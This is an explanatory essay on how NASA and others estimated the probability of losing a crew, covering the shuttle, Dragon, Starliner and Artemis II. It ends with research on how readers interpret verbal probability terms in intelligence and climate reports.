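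*2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, reports such a calculation for the whole shuttle, to which almost 200 engineers, astronauts, managers and others contributed. The mean estimate was a 1 in 85 chance of losing the crew and vehicle on a mission, with a 90% range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59. The largest contributor was strikes by small meteoroids and orbital debris, at 1 in 277, although neither shuttle accident had involved one. By 2026, some NASA managers doubted rankings of this kind.

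The same assessment put the chance of a catastrophic main-engine failure at 1 in 652 per mission. Of the estimates in Feynman's list, the closest are his own minimum of 1 in 500 and the Marshall engineers' 1 in 300. The assessment's figure is about 15 times Rocketdyne's estimate and 150 times management's. The comparison is rough, because NASA had improved the engines since 1986 and some of the earlier estimates may have covered failures the shuttle would survive. But any improvements make management's old estimate look worse, because it applied to the less reliable engines.

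### The tile study and the loss of Columbia

Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck attributed about 10% of the shuttle's total risk to the black tiles on its underside. About 15% of the tiles carried 85% of the tile risk, so an average tile in this group carried about 32 times as much risk as an average tile outside it. Some of the most critical tiles were not in the hottest areas, because a tile's risk also depended on how often debris hit it and what equipment lay behind it.

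The study had good data on debris damage to tiles but hardly any on what happened after a tile came off. Fischbeck told the Taipei Times (2003) that in the first 50 launches, debris had left marks of at least 2.5 centimetres on an average of 25 tiles per flight, with a range from three to 150. But only two tiles had come off in flight, and neither loss had damaged the skin underneath. The study therefore had to rely largely on engineering judgement to estimate the chances of burn-through and of a fatal failure behind the skin.

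The authors recommended that NASA inspect the bonds of the most critical tiles and reinforce the insulation on the external tank and boosters, because pieces of it could break off and hit the tiles. They calculated that these changes could cut the tile risk by about 70%. Since the tiles accounted for a tenth of the total risk, this would have lowered a whole-shuttle risk of 1 in 100 only to about 1 in 108. The changes could still have been good value, because inspecting a small share of the tiles costs much less than redesigning an engine.

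NASA's centres responded differently to the report. Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003) reports that Kennedy Space Center tested the critical zones and that Paté-Cornell heard Marshall had reinforced the attachment of the tank's foam. Johnson Space Center decided that the report gave no reason to change tile maintenance. But Fischbeck said NASA "took a lot of our advice to heart" and mentioned new foam at the top of the boosters and stricter limits on ice.

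On Columbia's last launch, a piece of foam up to 27 inches long broke off the external tank 81.7 seconds after lift-off. It hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to a case study by NASA (2013). Engineers analysed the possible damage during the mission and concluded that the crew was in no danger. Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing all seven people on board.

The foam struck the wing's leading edge around panels 5 to 9, which were made of reinforced carbon-carbon, not tile. Early news coverage assumed that the foam had damaged the tiles and treated the study as a warning of exactly this accident. The accident supported the study's broader claim that foam from the tank could breach the heat shield and destroy the shuttle on re-entry. It did not test the estimate that tiles carried 10% of the risk, or the split between critical and less critical tiles. Paté-Cornell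 told Ruvinsky that the study was a risk analysis, not a prediction.

The accident also illustrated how a risk could cross organisational boundaries within NASA. Marshall managed the tank and Kennedy managed the heat shield tiles, but loose foam from the tank could damage the tiles. Paté-Cornell and Dillon recall that people established this link only after a chemical analysis of the cavity where a tile had been.

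NASA had plenty of evidence about foam loss, the first step in this chain. Spaceflight Now reproduces the Columbia investigators' finding that foam came off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable images. Foam from the ramp that shed the fatal piece had come off on 7 of 72 missions, though NASA had not known about some of these cases. The tile study's debris figures were also out of date, because debris strikes increased after NASA changed how it applied the foam in the late 1990s to stop using Freon. Even an accurate estimate based on the first 50 flights would therefore have been too low for Columbia's last flight.

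### The early risk in hindsight

Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts used the latest risk model and 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at important points in the shuttle's history (Hamlin 2011, *Shuttle Risk Progression*). collectSPACE reports the results as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for the next 16, which ended with Challenger. The published paper, however, gives 1 in 12 for the first flight, as Orr (2015) notes. By the last flights, the estimate had fallen to about 1 in 90.

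Orr also cites a figure from NASA's model that Feynman never gave, a 1 in 600 chance that a software error would kill the crew during the first ascent. This doesn't necessarily undermine Feynman's praise for the software team, because 1 in 600 is only about 2% of the total risk on that flight.

The risk changed in steps. Hamlin found little improvement over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not yet dealt with the main dangers. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) report in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that the redesign after Challenger cut the total risk by about 40%, the switch away from Freon raised it by about 80%, and the changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%.

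Forecasts from the shuttle's early years were mostly much lower. Benjamin and colleagues report one of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, though another analysis gave 1 in 35. Paté-Cornell and Dillon attribute the low forecasts to the data. NASA required analysts to use its own experts' opinions as inputs, including the 1 in 100,000 for booster failure, and careful calculation couldn't correct an input like that.

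Even a detailed assessment done just before Challenger would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about five. Benjamin and colleagues found this by removing from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents and comparing the results. If the true risk was 1 in 10, such an assessment would have given about 1 in 50. That is a serious error, but management's estimate was too low by a factor of 10,000.

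Nuclear power gives a similar result. A 1975 study predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation, but three occurred worldwide in about 15,000 years. Benjamin and colleagues therefore suggest adding a margin for dangers that nobody has noticed or taken seriously enough. For a new system built under time pressure by an organisation that doesn't put safety first, they suggest a margin of about four times the calculated risk, bringing the total to about five times the calculated risk.

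The model behind the hindsight estimates gives heavy weight to boosters and foam partly because they destroyed two shuttles, so those losses can't independently confirm it. The number of losses provides a partial check. The estimated risk of loss was 1 in 9 for nine of the first 25 flights and 1 in 10 for the other 16, which implies 2.6 expected losses, and NASA had one. If the estimates are right, the chance of losing at most one shuttle was about 25%, so NASA's record was somewhat lucky but plausible.

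*How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* (Wall, 2026) quotes a March 2026 statement by NASA's inspector general that shuttle managers "thought they were operating at a 1 in 100 loss of crew threshold", when the actual risk on early flights was 1 in 10. This is hard to reconcile with Feynman's account, in which 1 in 100 was the engineers' estimate rather than the managers'. It better fits managers of the 1990s and 2000s, who had risk assessments near 1 in 100. "Threshold" may also mean a limit that managers intended to respect rather than an estimate of the risk they were running.

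Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* cites another shuttle figure from the same report, an "actual" risk of 1 in 70, which is close to the average over the whole programme. Most of these figures are compatible when we account for which flights each one covers and how it was derived.

| Chance of losing the crew on one flight | Flights it describes | Basis |
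|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Flights before Challenger | Managers' claim, with no reported calculation |
| About 1 in 10 | The first 25 | Recalculation at the end of the programme |
| 1 in 68 | All 135, on average | Two losses divided by 135 flights |
| 1 in 85 | A typical mission in 2009 | Probabilistic risk assessment |
| About 1 in 90 | The last flights | Recalculation at the end of the programme |

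Hamlin and colleagues called the 2009 estimate of 1 in 85 consistent with history, because two losses in the 129 flights up to then came to 1 in 65. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimate described a shuttle with the repairs that followed both accidents, while the historical rate included flights made before those repairs.

### The likelihood of two losses

If the risk is 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least one loss in the first 25 flights, the last of which was the Challenger accident, is about 22%. With management's estimate of 1 in 100,000, the chance is about 0.025%. Even the first accident was therefore strong evidence against that estimate.

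The full record is two losses and 133 safe flights. If the risk *p* is the same on every flight and flights are independent, the chance of exactly two losses is 9,045 × *p*² × (1 − *p*)¹³³, where 9,045 is the number of ways to choose two flights out of 135. This chance is about 24% at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and about one in a million at 1 in 100,000, so the record is roughly 260,000 times more likely under the engineers' estimate.

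Each loss favours the engineers' figure over management's by a factor of 1,000, so the two losses together favour it by a factor of a million. The safe flights reduce that factor to about 260,000. Someone who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of management's figure would have ended with odds of about 260 to 1 against it.

The same record is weak evidence for choosing between closer estimates, such as 1 in 60 and 1 in 90. The chance of exactly two losses is about 27% at 1 in 60 and 25% at 1 in 90, so a reader who initially thought the two rates equally likely would now give 1 in 60 a probability of just under 52%. If the true risk were constant at 1 in 60, it would take about 2,500 flights on average, or more than 500 years at the shuttle's average pace, for the odds to reach 20 to 1 in favor of that rate over 1 in 90.

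A different outcome on one flight could have changed this slight preference. The astronaut Mike Mullane recalled in the Taipei Times that part of a booster's tip broke off during a 1988 launch and hit Atlantis, damaging several hundred tiles and knocking one off. Big Think counts the mission as a near miss that could have raised the total to three losses. With a third loss, the record would have favoured 1 in 60 over 1 in 90 by about 1.6 to 1.

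The assumption of constant risk is also false if Hamlin's results are even roughly right. This matters little when estimates differ a thousandfold, since no plausible history of repairs would make 1 in 100,000 fit the flight record. It matters more for 1 in 60 and 1 in 90, because the risk may have been 1 in 60 at one time and 1 in 90 at another. A reader choosing between them for a particular flight has to examine the assessment's inputs.

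### Estimates for Dragon and Starliner

NASA now buys seats to the International Space Station on commercial capsules. It estimated the loss-of-crew probability at 1 in 276 for SpaceX's Crew Dragon and 1 in 295 for Boeing's Starliner. Both are below the 1 in 200 limit that the inspector general gives for a 210-day commercial mission.

The estimates for Starliner and Dragon differ by about 7%, or roughly one lost crew in 4,000 flights. The 2009 shuttle assessment drew on far more flight data, yet the top of its uncertainty range was twice the bottom. The ranking of Starliner as slightly safer than Dragon therefore meant almost nothing.

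NASA's Office of Inspector General counts 12 crewed Dragon missions since the spacecraft was certified in 2020. The chance of 12 flights without a loss is about 96% if the risk per flight is 1 in 276, as NASA estimates, and 78% if it is 1 in 50, more than five times higher. Dragon's safe flights therefore only slightly favor NASA's estimate, since they are about 1.2 times as likely under it as under the higher risk.

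Starliner carried a crew for the first time in June 2024. As it approached the station, thrusters failed and it lost some of its ability to manoeuvre. It docked, but NASA later sent it home without its two astronauts, who returned on a Dragon. In a count of lost crews, this flight is a success. A safe outcome was almost certain if the risk of losing the crew was 1 in 295 and 90% likely if it was 1 in 10, so the count is no reason to reject either figure.

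Counted as a near miss, the flight could be much stronger evidence. Suppose that an emergency like this one kills the crew one time in ten. If such emergencies happened on 1 flight in 30, they would account for the entire risk of 1 in 295 that NASA estimated. Under that estimate, the chance of seeing one on the first crewed flight was therefore at most about 3%. If such an emergency kills the crew only one time in 100, the limit rises to 34% and the flight is hardly surprising. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a study that applied similar reasoning to the shuttle's near misses before Challenger and found that those near misses could have indicated a much higher failure probability.

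In 2026 NASA reported that the investigation had found hardware failures, "qualification gaps", poor leadership and a breakdown in culture, which combined to create risks inconsistent with its safety standards. Qualification testing shows whether hardware can work in the conditions it will meet. Where that testing has gaps, the failure rates in a risk assessment depend more on judgement than they appear to. For most new systems, Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin of one to four times the calculated risk, which would raise the estimate from 1 in 295 to between 1 in 148 and 1 in 59.

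NASA eventually classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*, one criterion for the category is a cost of at least $2 million, and this mishap cost about $200 million. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the decision also reflected what could have happened if Starliner had failed to dock. But the classification does not include a probability that the crew would have died, which an analyst would need to revise the estimate.

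NASA did not initially classify the flight as a mishap, although the cost was far over the limit. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* reports that Isaacman attributed this to concern for the programme's reputation. An analyst who relied on NASA's mishap classifications to update the 1 in 295 figure would have missed the flight for more than a year after the capsule returned.

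## The approval of Artemis II without a published failure probability

On 12 March 2026, NASA finished its flight readiness review for Artemis II, a ten-day trip around the Moon with four astronauts. It would be the first crewed flight of the Space Launch System (SLS) rocket and the Orion capsule, which had flown together only once, on Artemis I in late 2022.

The managers approved the flight after two days of discussion, with the crew listening from Houston. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said people had been given quiet time to raise dissenting concerns, "and there were none" (Wattles, *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch*). The lack of dissent shows that everyone was willing to launch, but not that they agreed on the size of the risk.

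At the briefing afterwards, reporters repeatedly asked for a numerical estimate of the risk. Honeycutt replied that NASA had "pursued" assessments of the chance of losing the mission or the crew, but that he wasn't sure "we understand what they mean". Lori Glaze, the acting head of the directorate in charge of Artemis, said she wouldn't put a number on it. Honeycutt then discussed how the dangers ranked in NASA's modelling, so the agency had done at least part of a probabilistic risk assessment. Neither official made clear whether NASA had calculated an overall probability for Artemis II.

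Honeycutt did offer a loose comparison, according to *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* About half of new rockets have failed on their first flight, while a programme that launches regularly might expect a failure rate of about 1 in 50 on its second or third flight. Artemis II was a second flight, but it came about three and a half years after the first, so Honeycutt placed its risk somewhere between those two rates.

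Honeycutt's range referred to "the mission going exactly like we want to", and a crew can survive a mission that fails. If the rocket failed during launch, for example, an abort motor could still pull the capsule clear. For the first crewed flight of SpaceX's Dragon, NASA put the chance of losing the mission at 1 in 60 and the chance of losing the crew at 1 in 276. If the same ratio held for Artemis II, his range would imply a loss-of-crew probability between about 1 in 9 and 1 in 230. The ratio could well be worse for a flight to the Moon, because a crew in trouble there is days from home.

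### Honeycutt's reasons

Honeycutt mainly argued that NASA had too little data. Artemis I launched successfully, but a single success has a 50% chance if the risk of failure is 1 in 2 and a 98% chance if the risk is 1 in 50. The success is therefore weak evidence for the lower risk, which makes it less than twice as likely. The long gap between launches weakens this evidence further, because a team that rarely launches has fewer chances to practise and catch mistakes.

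Analysts could use the records of many familiar SLS parts. Its main engines came from the shuttle, and more than 500 engines of the type on its upper stage had flown on other rockets. But analysts can learn little from an engine's record about how it will behave in a new combination, and they can't include a failure in their estimates if nobody has thought of it.

The resulting error can be large, as it was for the space shuttle. According to Spaceflight Now's *Lunar demo mission to provide ‘stress test’ for NASA’s Artemis moon program*, Bill Gerstenmaier, a former head of human spaceflight at NASA, said that engineers had put the chance of losing the crew on the first shuttle flight between 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000. NASA later put it at 1 in 12, which is about 40 to 400 times higher.

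Honeycutt's more recent example was Artemis I. Before that flight, NASA estimated a 1 in 890 chance of catastrophic failure during entry, descent and landing. Orion came back with chunks of its heat shield missing. The capsule survived, so the flight didn't refute the estimate, but it revealed a kind of damage that NASA had not expected.

Honeycutt also described NASA's approach as qualitative and said that managers do better by working through problems in detail than by relying on probabilities, according to a rough transcript of the briefing by Keith Cowing, who runs the website NASA Watch. A reader posted the transcript under Zimmerman's *A day-by-day description of the entire Artemis-2 manned mission*. Lovingood had taken a similar position at Marshall, but he claimed near certainty when pressed, whereas Honeycutt gave a range that made the flight sound more dangerous than most official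 estimates would have.

Honeycutt also distrusted the assessment's ranking of dangers, which could help decide which part to improve first. If an analyst has underestimated every danger by about the same factor, the ranking will be right even though the total is wrong, but errors are rarely that even.

### The published estimate for Artemis I

In 2022, NASA put the chance of losing Orion on Artemis I at 1 in 125, even though SLS had never flown. If NASA could estimate the risk then, it should have been able to do so in 2026, when it had data from one flight. If the heat shield damage had since reduced NASA's confidence in such estimates, that would be a good reason to publish a wider range, such as 1 in 20 to 1 in 200, and to explain why it was so wide.

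The Artemis I estimate was detailed enough for outsiders to calculate the risk of each phase of the flight. The estimated chance of losing the capsule was 1 in 260 from a failure during launch and 1 in 890 during the return. Subtracting both from the total leaves about 1 in 330 for the time in space. Launch therefore accounted for nearly half the risk, and the return for about 14%.

Readers could also see why the number for Artemis I didn't apply directly to Artemis II. Artemis I had no working abort motor for the first three minutes, and its managers were prepared to continue after faults that would have stopped a crewed flight. It was also due to spend 38 days in space, so if debris risk is proportional to time, a ten-day flight would have about a quarter of that risk. Other differences pointed to a higher risk for Artemis II. It carried life-support equipment that Artemis I had lacked,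 and the heat shield problem was now known.

Honeycutt's most specific complaint was about tiny meteoroids and orbital debris, which NASA's modelling ranked as the biggest single risk in human spaceflight. He accepted that the danger was real but pointed out that the last two disasters had happened "going uphill", presumably meaning Challenger and the foam strike on Columbia.

This objection is weaker than it sounds. Debris can be the largest single cause of risk even if launch is the most dangerous phase, because launch risk is spread over many causes. The shuttle's history is also weak evidence against the ranking. At the 1 in 277 risk per flight that NASA's analysts estimated for debris in 2009, the chance of flying 135 missions without losing a shuttle to debris is about 61%. NASA had also repaired the faults behind both accidents, which should have moved debris up the ranking.

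Honeycutt may still be right that the model overestimates the risk from debris or underestimates the risk from launch. He could raise the question because analysts had ranked the two risks, and he could compare their ranking with the accidents. If they had rated both "medium", he would have had no ranking to dispute. Outsiders could have examined a published total risk estimate for Artemis II in the same way, for instance by asking why it was higher or lower than 1 in 125.

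### Loss-of-crew thresholds for the Moon landings

Two days before the briefing, NASA's inspector general published an audit of the lunar landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building. For the first two landing missions, the audit gives loss-of-crew thresholds of 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole trip, from launch to splashdown. These numbers soon appeared in coverage of Artemis II, although that mission would not land. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) explains that the auditors wrote their report before NASA turned Artemis III into a test in Earth orbit and moved the first landing to Artemis IV.

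A threshold is the most risk that NASA will accept, while an estimate is the risk that its analysts think a mission carries. For Dragon, NASA required SpaceX to show a loss-of-crew probability no worse than 1 in 270, and the estimate for the first crewed flight was 1 in 276. If a new analysis had changed the estimate to 1 in 150, the requirement would have stayed the same and Dragon would have failed to meet it.

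Press reports blurred the two. The 1 in 30 figure was a limit on the risk of losing the crew of a landing mission, while Honeycutt's range described the chance of a flight around the Moon going less than perfectly. *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* presents 1 in 30 as the inspector general's estimate of the risk and calls Honeycutt's range consistent with it. Spaceflight Now calls the figure a "threshold" but sets it beside the 1 in 10 risk that Apollo crews faced, which makes it easy to mistake for an estimate. According to New Space Economy, estimates at the time of the audit showed SpaceX's lander meeting both thresholds. The estimated risk could therefore have been just under the limits or far below them.

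The thresholds roughly indicate the risk NASA would tolerate in the parts of a landing mission that resemble Artemis II. If the whole trip may carry a risk of 1 in 30 and operations at the Moon may account for 1 in 40, about 1 in 120 remains for everything else. This is close to the 1 in 125 for Artemis I, which Spaceflight Now described in 2022 as more risk than NASA would accept with people on board. NASA may have become more tolerant, or it may never have applied one limit to all these flights. The reader who posted Cowing's transcript also mentions a limit of 1 in 75 for crewed SLS and Orion missions, citing a 2014 report by NASA's safety advisers. If that limit still applied, Honeycutt's doubts about 1 in 50 would have raised the question of whether Artemis II exceeded it, although the two figures may again describe different events.

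### The argument over the heat shield

The public dispute about Artemis II mostly concerned its heat shield. Orion's shield consists of just under 200 blocks of Avcoat, a material meant to char and wear away slowly. NASA's investigators concluded that gas had built up inside the blocks on Artemis I until pieces cracked and broke off. The shield for Artemis II was already attached to the capsule, and according to Fortune (2026) it was even less permeable than the first, which made the same failure more likely. Replacing it would have delayed the mission, so NASA chose a steeper return that would expose the shield to high temperatures for less time.

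NASA argued that the crew would survive even if the shield broke again. Chang's *Coming home may be the most dangerous part of Moon mission* describes simulations in which any block that reached a certain temperature cracked and lost a whole layer, and the exposed area then heated faster and lost another. Enough of the shield survived to protect the crew in every variation of the return the engineers tried. They also considered the loss of an entire block and found that the carbon fibre and titanium structure underneath would keep the cabin intact.

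This kind of argument doesn't need a probability, because if the crew survives the worst case, it doesn't matter how often it happens. But the argument works only if the engineers have found the worst case. Charlie Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield expert, thought they had not, because NASA didn't understand the physics of the cracks. According to TechSpot, he complained that NASA's "simplistic" model could predict when cracking would start but not the stresses that make cracks grow.

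Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, reviewed the investigation for NASA and agreed with Camarda that it lacked a physics-based model. But he thought such a model was almost impossible to build for Avcoat, and that NASA's assumptions were conservative enough to compensate for not having one. Probabilities might have shown how much the two men disagreed about the resulting risk, but only Camarda gave one. His hunch was that the crew had a 95% chance of returning safely, or a 1 in 20 chance of disaster.

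In Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*, heat shield engineer Ed Pope put the risk of the shield failing between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50. If he meant a failure that would kill the crew, even 1 in 50 is about 18 times NASA's old figure of 1 in 890 for the whole return. Neither critic published a calculation, so their estimates are better evidence of how concerned they were than of how large the risk was.

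NASA's leaders answered in qualitative terms, with a senior official feeling "very confident" and the administrator, Jared Isaacman, speaking of "lots of margin to spare". Margin is the distance between the expected conditions and the ones that would cause a failure. Converting it into a probability requires knowing how far the real conditions might differ from the expected ones, and the two sides disagreed about that.

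| Figure | What it describes | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 125 | Losing the uncrewed Orion on Artemis I | NASA's calculated estimate |
| 1 in 2 to 1 in 50 | Artemis II not going exactly as planned | Honeycutt's comparison with other rockets |
| 1 in 30 | Losing the crew on one of the first two landing missions | Threshold |
| 1 in 20 | The Artemis II crew not returning safely | Camarda's hunch |
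| 1 in 5 to 1 in 50 | Failure of the Artemis II heat shield | Pope's judgement |

Much of the argument took place in interviews. NASA withheld photographs of the damaged heat shield from the public until its inspector general published them in May 2024. In January 2026, Isaacman invited Camarda and Olivas to a day of technical presentations, which two selected reporters could attend, according to Moon Monday. Camarda writes in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that Isaacman opened by saying the decision to fly was final, and that Camarda was not allowed to present his case. The meeting resolved Olivas's remaining doubts but did not convince Camarda.

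However, NASA did expose its reasoning to outside criticism. Paul Hill, who led an independent review, told The Planetary Society for *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* that he had expected to reject the plan and was surprised that NASA's case was better than he had thought. Olivas offered to hear from employees who were afraid to speak up, and none contacted him. This is more openness to criticism than Feynman found in the shuttle programme, and it gives some weight to the lack of dissent at the readiness review.

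### Evidence from the flight

Artemis II returned safely on 10 April 2026. Camarda had given this outcome a 95% chance, while a failure risk of 1 in 125 implied a 99% chance. Someone who considered the two estimates equally likely before the flight would now give the lower risk a probability of about 51%. The launch is slightly more informative about Honeycutt's range, because two successes in a row are about four times as likely if SLS fails once in 50 flights as if it fails once in two.

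The condition of the shield is better evidence than the safe landing, because NASA and its critics disagreed about whether the new path would prevent the earlier damage. In October, NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed the shield "performed as expected". This supports NASA's explanation of the cracks and its decision to change the path. It is weaker support for the claim that the crew would have survived losing a whole block, because only a badly damaged shield could have tested that. The result also applies only to one design on one path, and NASA has already made the Avcoat for later missions more porous.

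Other systems gave more cause for concern. *'Cabin leak suspected'* (Dobrijevic, 2026) reports astronaut Victor Glover's account of a warning about a suspected cabin leak 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn. Glover said that a difference of five minutes could have changed everything. An analyst could use such a warning to revise the estimated chance of a leak, or of a false alarm that leads to a bad decision. NASA does not seem to have published a loss-of-crew probability for Artemis II since the flight, so outsiders have no official figure to revise.

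## How readers interpret probability words in intelligence, climate and aviation documents

When a senior NASA official felt "very confident" about the Artemis II heat shield, outsiders couldn't tell what chance of failure the phrase implied. American intelligence analysts encountered the same problem in 1951, and psychologists have since measured how differently readers interpret such phrases.

### The "serious possibility" of an invasion

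In March 1951, US intelligence agencies concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union and its allies "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the drafting. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman, who had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other Board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

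The disagreement within the Board troubled Kent more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. The members had gone over the sentence together and believed they agreed on it. The estimate was the Board's 29th in about five months, and Kent wondered how many of the earlier agreements had hidden similar differences. If the members had written down their odds before choosing a phrase, as the engineers at Marshall did for Feynman, they would have noticed the disagreement quickly.

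The invasion did not happen. The member who had a 20% chance of invasion in mind had given this outcome an 80% chance, and the member who had 80% in mind had given it a 20% chance, so the result favoured the lower estimate by four to one. Nobody could use the outcome to judge the published sentence, though, because an event can be a serious possibility and still not happen.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a more damaging misunderstanding from ten years later. Unlike Kent's Board, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had agreed on a number. They put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the report thought people would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were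 favourable, and he approved the Bay of Pigs invasion.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the vocabulary. They began with 11 phrases and gave up, because the evidence was too rough to support so many distinctions. Their second version had five:

- "almost certain", 93%, give or take about 6 points
- "probable", 75%, give or take about 12
- "chances about even", 50%, give or take about 10
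- "probably not", 30%, give or take about 10
- "almost certainly not", 7%, give or take about 5

They kept "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled out modifying it with words such as "serious". The agencies never adopted the table as a standard. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought he was giving language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too, and would miss the intended meaning however carefully the writer chose the word. Kent admitted this and wrote that he deplored it.

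He also noticed that a table can't keep readers from dismissing serious risks. A 30% chance of something grave is alarming, but a writer who follows the table has to call it "improbable" or "unlikely", and a busy reader may then ignore it.

### Tests of the climate panel's scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has adopted the kind of scale Kent wanted. The scale has seven terms, which the panel's reports define in a table. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understood the terms as the panel intended.

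The researchers recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, about 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), such as a statement that heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent. For each sentence, the volunteers used a slider to mark the probability they thought the wording was meant to convey, and then the lowest and highest values it might have been meant to convey. One group saw only the sentences. Another could also open the IPCC's table of probability words and their number ranges at any time. Two more groups saw a number range beside the word in every sentence. One of these groups saw the IPCC's range, and the other saw a narrower range within it.

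| Term | Official meaning | Median answer, no range beside the word | Median answer, range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When no range appeared beside the word, the median reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely", and a quarter of the volunteers read "very likely" as less than 70%. Access to the table helped only a little. When Budescu and colleagues printed the range in the sentence itself, the share of answers outside the official range fell from 53% to 41%.

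The results for the "unlikely" terms may be too pessimistic. The researchers rewrote four of the panel's sentences to balance the terms, which left some with a double negative, such as that it is "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue" to become more frequent. Anyone who missed the "not" would have given a high probability. The results for "very likely" don't have this problem.

A later survey repeated the comparison in 17 languages and collected almost 11,000 valid responses. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) found that the public in every sample read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. As before, printing the ranges brought readers closer to the official meanings. It also made their interpretations more alike across languages.

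The panel could also move its definitions towards ordinary usage. Budescu and other colleagues derived ranges from how American respondents used the words, then checked them against answers from Australia and Britain. About 40% of those answers matched the new ranges, compared with 26% for the panel's own. Adopting such ranges would make "very likely" easier to understand but less informative, since it would have to cover probabilities well below 90%.

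Readers who agree on the meaning of "very unlikely" may still disagree about the event it describes. One sentence in the 2009 experiment was about a "large abrupt transition" in an ocean current, and readers could differ over how large and how abrupt a change that meant. The 2009 paper therefore advises authors to define the event precisely before attaching a probability to it.

Neither scale would be much use for describing the risk of a rocket launch. The panel's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so it would apply both to NASA's estimate of 1 in 125 for Artemis I and to the 1 in 100,000 that its managers once claimed for the shuttle. Kent's lowest band goes down only to about 2%, so it covers neither figure.

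### Forecasts rounded into words

Even when a probability word has a published range, readers can't tell whether a forecast lies near the top or the bottom of it. To measure how much this matters, researchers need to score forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Since no one invaded Yugoslavia in 1951, the Board member at 20% would score 0.2², or 0.04. Kent, at 65%, would score about 0.42, and the member at 80% would score 0.64. A single score may reflect luck, so researchers average many.

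Friedman and colleagues applied the score to a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They used 888,328 forecasts from 1,832 people on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The forecasters answered in percentages. The researchers rounded each answer to the middle of the range that a probability word would cover and calculated how much worse the scores became.

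One of the scales tested was the seven-word scale that the US Director of National Intelligence recommends. Another had three equal levels, to imitate "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence. The coarsest had two, to imitate phrases such as "we judge that", which mean only that something is more likely than not. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score.

| Forecasters | Seven official words | Three levels | Two levels |
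|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| All forecasters | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| "Superforecasters", the top 2% each year | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Rounding caused the largest percentage losses for the best forecasters because their errors were small to begin with. If a forecaster says 95% and the event happens, the score is 0.0025. Rounding the forecast to 83%, the middle of the top third, raises the score to about 0.028, which is 11 times as high but still good. A few questions like this also raise the average loss. The median loss for superforecasters on the three-level scale was 55%.

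The paper makes a strong case against scales with two or three levels, but a much weaker one against seven well-chosen words, since using the official scale made most people's scores less than 1% worse. Boundary placement also mattered. Superforecasters' scores worsened by an average of 40% with seven equal ranges, compared with 6% with the official scale, which has narrower ranges near 0% and 100%. However, these figures assume that readers understand each word exactly as defined. The climate experiments suggest that few people do, so the loss in practice is probably larger.

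The ability to use finer numbers was fairly common. Forecasters who had an hour of probability training or worked in teams could make finer distinctions than others. Education and numeracy made little difference once the researchers accounted for forecasting skill. This weakens the argument that only mathematically minded analysts should give numbers.

The exception was at the extremes, where rounding ordinary forecasters' probabilities below about 14% or above 86% towards the middle slightly improved the median score. This suggests that many of these forecasts were overconfident. Superforecasters still did better with their original numbers. Tournament forecasters got feedback on their forecasts, which they made an average of 76 days before the question closed. Estimates of catastrophic risk fall at the low end of the probability scale, and the people who make them rarely get such feedback.

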